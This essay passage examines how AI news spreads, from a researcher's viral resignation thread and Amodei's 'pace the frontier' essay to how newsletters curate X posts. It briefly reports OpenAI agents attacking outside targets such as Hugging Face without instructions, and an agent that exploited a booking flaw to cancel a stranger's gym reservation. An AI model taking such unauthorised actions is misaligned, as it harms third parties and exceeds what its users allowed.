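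Details changed as the story spread. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) wrongly introduced Coxon as a former safety researcher. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objected that a conditional warning turns into a forecast when people repeat it as a date. Coxon's "end of the decade" and Hubinger's "next decade" also end about six years apart. Readers can easily combine them into a claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030, which neither man made.

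Some of the attacks on Coxon were also inaccurate. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon had reached such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, rejected the extinction scenario but defended Coxon against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic. Marcus thought the claims might have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Bloom could settle the Erdős dispute by explaining what his own website meant, but nobody has similar authority over the probability of extinction.

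### What a view count measures

X counts a view when it shows a post to a logged-in user, whether or not the user stops to read it. Someone who sees the post on a phone and again on a laptop counts twice. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) first reports more than 100 million views for Coxon's thread, but later describes them as "over 100 million accounts". The view count doesn't support the second claim, because X does not show how many separate people the views represent. The count also excludes people who heard about the thread on television.

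The view count also depends on the date. Axios reported 115 million views on September 9, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million the next day. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), published on September 15, includes a copy of the opening post with 169 million views, 791,000 likes, 164,000 reposts and 19,900 replies. About one view in 200 led to a like, and one in 8,500 to a reply. All these figures are for the first post alone, so they don't show how many people read the other six. They also don't separate supporters from opponents, and angry replies help a post spread too. Bremmer's reply had 20,300 views.

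View counts are more useful for comparing similar posts. Jan Leike's resignation post, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, gave much the same warning and drew about 1 million. X changed its ranking in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large to ignore.

Paddo credits the colleagues who quickly backed Coxon. Lambert and Lichtenberg put more weight on the audience. Lambert points to that summer's hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and to AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, while Lichtenberg points to growing anger about data centres, which a majority of Americans had come to oppose since the spring. All of this probably helped, and luck may explain the rest. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each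 time people hear it. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones, so Coxon's enormous reach does not make him more credible than Sharma.

### The call for a slowdown

On September 12, four days after the thread, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on his own website. He wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

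The thread does not seem to have caused the essay. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported that by July 28, before the thread, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually had 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. Amodei took his essay's title from the letter. He named two things that had convinced him, neither of them Coxon's resignation: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without instructions to do so.

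The thread may have hastened the essay's publication, and it certainly gave the essay a larger audience. On September 13 Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Paddo gives this agreement little weight, because Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei proposed to keep building at a slower pace.

Other executives responded mostly on X. Elon Musk reposted the essay, writing "Dario is right", and Altman wrote that pacing would be worth the considerable sacrifice. Mark Zuckerberg argued there that each lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe speed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Hassabis supported the plan's direction, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces made new laws unnecessary.

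Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the labs on X to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. One company can indeed slow down alone, but then its competitors overtake it. Amodei's plan depends on an agreement among rivals, and he wrote that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

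President Trump answered outside X. He told journalists in Ireland on September 13 that "negative forces" were raising exaggerated fears and that the United States had to stay ahead of China (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he wrote on Truth Social, his own platform, that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, 2026). The media scholar Dave Karpf, who posted his first reactions on Bluesky, attacked the plan for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed that the race was dangerous but asked why the company winning it should help set the rules.

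In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, a charge he had made against Clark a year earlier.

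## How newsletters turn X posts into a lasting record

Few arguments on X get as much television coverage as Jacob Coxon's resignation did. Most drop out of view within a day, and people who don't use the platform usually hear about them from a newsletter writer who reads X for a living. The writer follows a set of accounts, picks out the posts that seem to matter, copies their text, adds an opinion, and publishes the result on a page that anyone can still find a year later.

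Zvi Mowshowitz is the main example. A former trader and professional Magic: The Gathering player, he wrote about Covid-19 before turning mostly to AI. His free newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, usually has five posts a week, including a numbered roundup of the week in AI. *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Mowshowitz as guest, introduces the newsletter as the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle. The podcast is a friendly source, since this was his eleventh appearance, but it is hard to name a rival to the newsletter.

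*Who I Follow*, a guide by another newsletter writer who spends hours a day keeping up with AI, counted 11 posts and about 97,000 words in Mowshowitz's chronicle in the first half of April 2026. At 250 words a minute, that is six and a half hours of reading, or nearly half an hour a day. The guide ranks Mowshowitz first among all sources on AI and advises people to skim him. His table of contents makes this easier by showing in bold the sections he considers most important. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) announced in *AI #194* that he would give a talk in Washington on keeping up with AI in limited time.

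### How Mowshowitz reads X

In March 2022 he told readers that using Twitter well required a multi-column reader such as Tweetdeck, good judgement about whom to follow, lists, and being ready to unfollow, mute and block. Tweetdeck shows several feeds side by side, each in chronological order. He wanted to see every post from the people he had chosen and to know when he had reached the end, which he couldn't do with the default feed.

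He read back through people's posts before deciding whether to follow them, because one good post is weak evidence of their average quality. He suspected that more than about 300 people was too many to follow. He sorted everyone else into lists by topic, ideally with 20 to 100 members each, so that he could read about economics in one sitting and ignore politics for the rest of the day. He deliberately put people he thought wrong and obnoxious on the politics list, because he wanted to know what they were saying. He muted people who merely wasted his time, which hides their posts, and blocked those who seemed to want a fight.

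Mowshowitz still uses the same four tools in 2026, but differently. AI now comes up in discussions of nearly everything, so separate lists stopped being worth the trouble. He merged his AI list, his list of rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and the accounts he followed into one list called "All", which he is committed to reading in full. He now follows people mostly as a social signal, and also to see their conversations with others. He follows about 300 accounts and thinks 500 might be better.

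He also blocks people more readily than he used to, because blocked users can now still see the posts of the person who blocked them, which he thinks makes a block a much smaller step. He will block someone for rudeness or dull AI-written text, unless that person has been worth reading in the past. He tries not to block people mainly for holding opposing views, even when they are fairly obnoxious about it, because that would distort his view of the debate. This is probably his most important rule, since what he reads becomes other people's record.

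He used to call the For You feed horrid, but it has improved since X changed it in July to favour mutuals, and he now calls it "playable". He thinks each post there may be worth more than a post on his own list to somebody who reads only a little. Using the feed takes discipline, because each like or reply leads X to show more of the same. He still doesn't use it for work, because it has no end and anyone who also reads a list sees many posts twice. Most of his readers don't need to see everything, so they might sensibly choose the feed instead.

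### What an issue is made of

*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the issue of December 3, opens with a summary of the week that contains 14 links. Seven go to Mowshowitz's own earlier posts, three to X, and four to websites of the organisations concerned, such as the National Security Agency and OpenAI. None goes to a newspaper or a research paper. The previous week's issue, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), opens with 13 links, of which four go to his own posts, two to X, and seven elsewhere, mostly to interviews, lectures and blogs.

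This count is based on where each link leads, so it misses any X posts quoted inside his earlier pieces. An opening summary also covers the biggest stories, which tend to have official documents behind them. Further down an issue, the sources look different. From the start of *AI #181*, published in August 2026, through its story about a gym-booking agent, there are 18 block quotations, 13 with a person's name in front and five from companies. Most of the 13 are probably X posts, since that is how he normally prints them. Counting only quotations also makes X look more dominant than it is, because in the same stretch he retells other news in his own words, such as a $2 million book deal that collapsed over suspicions that the author had used AI.

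Passages from three issues suggest that Mowshowitz relies on X less for the main facts of a big story than for reactions, anecdotes and small news, though three issues are too few to represent a series of nearly 200. In the lead item of *AI #197*, for example, he covers a call by American security agencies and eight technology companies for a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. He links to both joint statements and uses X only for the reaction of Cloudflare's chief executive, who confirmed that it was a big deal.

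In the same summary, Mowshowitz writes that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a paper calling for the "neutralization" of AIs, which he describes as removing any grounds for claiming that they deserve rights. He links to a critic's post on X and to CAIS's own post about the paper, but not to the paper itself, so a reader who wants the full argument has to look for it through X. He calls the proposal "extremely terrible" and the negative reactions well deserved, gives some reasons, and puts off proper coverage until the next week. Until then, readers who rely on the newsletter have his verdict and a one-sentence summary of the proposal.

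Mowshowitz quotes an anecdote that Andrew Curran posted about a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to move him up the waitlist for a popular gym class. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone's reservation, cancelled the first person's, and couldn't undo it. In the same month, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted a remark on his blog about a system with "zero authorisations checks" on cancelling other people's reservations. Curran's wording is so close to that remark that he and Willison probably drew on the same written account. The story is plausible, but two people repeating one account don't confirm it.

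X can also be the original source. Of the five X links in the December and November openings, three lead to people or organisations speaking for themselves, including a long reply by Dario Amodei to the charge that Anthropic plans to hand power over to AI. The other two lead to CAIS's critic and to an outside account that reported that Anthropic had shortened its computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A link to Anthropic would have served readers better in that last case.

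### Digests made by software

AI News, a newsletter for engineers, includes a section called "AI Twitter Recap". People choose which accounts it covers, and a language model selects and summarises the posts. The recap is much faster to read than Mowshowitz's newsletter, but it quotes little of the posts. One reader liked it but still didn't feel he could skip X, so he wrote an app that collects every X post linked in his favourite newsletters into a single feed. He then blocked X's home page on weekdays. He prefers having newsletter editors choose his feed to leaving it to X.

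Digg picks accounts by their connections on X. This avoids one editor's blind spots but favours people who are already prominent. A careful researcher with few well-known followers has a better chance with Mowshowitz, who judges accounts by reading them.

The newest option is to have an AI assistant do the reading. Manton Reece, a software developer who stopped posting to Twitter over a decade ago, was annoyed that AI people were still there and that he kept checking on them. In *AI news without using X* (Reece, 2026) he describes a scheduled task in ChatGPT that looks for recent posts by notable OpenAI and Anthropic employees, summarises the most important and links to the originals. He says it works well, though he doesn't know how it accesses the posts. His prompt specifies the companies and topics, but ChatGPT, itself an OpenAI product, selects the notable people and important posts,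 including his news about OpenAI, without giving reasons. A critic of both companies who works at neither would not appear in the digest unless Reece changed the prompt.

Mowshowitz looked into something similar for his own reading and estimated that having an AI process his whole feed would cost tens of dollars a day. At his consulting rate of $1,000 an hour, saving a few minutes would cover the expense, and he was willing to pay for a filter that was good enough. He thinks X's later fee for posts with links ruined the idea.

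### How faithful the copy is

A post quoted in a newsletter can still be read after its author deletes it, as Kevin Weil did with his claim about the Erdős problems, and readers don't need an X account to see it. But Mowshowitz says that in his newsletter he corrects typos, moves paragraph breaks and edits quotations for length while trying to preserve the context. He marks gaps with an ellipsis and some paraphrases with square brackets, but says his changes will typically be unmarked. He advises readers to check the original source where it matters. They can't do that once a post is deleted, so a screenshot or web archive is then better evidence of the exact words.

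He doesn't remove published material when a source later asks for confidentiality. If people ask him to stop mentioning them altogether, he tries to comply unless they are too involved in events, so the record may have gaps that readers can't see.

A newsletter most improves the order in which people meet an argument. On X, someone may see an angry reply hours before the post it answers, or never see that post. During their argument about links, Nikita Bier complained that Nate Silver was quoting him without context. Mowshowitz printed the exchange at length, with remarks from several bystanders on both sides, so anyone can now judge that complaint. In the gym story, he quoted Curran's view that the agent was at least "aligned to the user" because it did what the man had asked, and replied that an agent that gets somebody a paperclip by murdering his neighbour has not done what that person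 wanted. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out that week, some people said it would turn the leading models into commodities. Mowshowitz pointed to a middling benchmark score and also reminded readers how often people had made the same prediction before.

All of this is one man's commentary, and he states his opinions openly. He thinks advanced AI may well kill everyone, and he has the last word in every exchange he prints. A reader who knows this can partly correct for it, at least for the arguments he includes.

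Errors are harder to correct for. Mowshowitz says that he can't fully check everything, given how fast he works and that he charges nothing. He tries to say how much he doubts a source, and he holds back claims that seem too shaky. When someone points out a mistake, he fixes the web version, but the email has already gone out, and he mentions only important corrections in later posts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander warns that he hasn't independently verified each link, and that commenters typically find evidence that two or three per post are wrong or misleading. The true number is presumably higher, since this counts only the errors that readers catch.

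Shorter digests have less room to express doubt. In *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, Wissner-Gross (2026) covered Anthropic's release of figures on how well its base models predict text. He linked to Anthropic's page and included its warning about what the measure leaves out. His next sentence reported rankings that three X users had made from the figures, including an estimate that China would not catch up until late 2027. He identified the users only as "one", "another" and "a third", and mentioned a method for only one of them, who had compared how well each lab's models predict parliamentary speech. An unnamed user's guess and a company's published data thus appear one sentence apart in the same confident tone, and the next writer may well cite the newsletter for both.

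A record built from X posts also leaves out people the curator never reads. In *Monthly Roundup #48*, which covers everything except AI, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that he has less material than usual, partly because most people he follows have moved their attention to AI, though presumably just as much was happening elsewhere that month. *AI #162*, from the spring of 2026, gives a clearer example. Someone asks on X whether it is just his bubble or whether people have stopped saying that AI is hype and hitting a wall. Another user replies that the idea is still common on Instagram, and the policy writer Dean Ball says that "Twitter-legible US elites" have largely dropped it. Mowshowitz prints all three posts, so his readers do learn that opinion differs elsewhere. He comments that people on Bluesky or Instagram, in Western Europe and in the global south are still in denial, and that anyone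 in denial "rapidly stops mattering".

He is right that AI had not hit a wall. But people who are wrong about its progress still vote and sit on juries, and some of them write laws. They may also be right about other things, such as how a data centre affects a town's electricity bills. A newsletter writer who treats them as irrelevant will be late to notice when they start to matter.

Readers can get around part of this by adding a source that draws on different material. *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, mainly covers a few research papers at a time. *Import AI 482* led with a benchmark from a Shenzhen research institute for tuning software to Huawei's chips, which Clark could find without its authors posting on X. His selection has its own slant, since he helps run a frontier lab, and papers are no better than posts at showing what people outside the field think.
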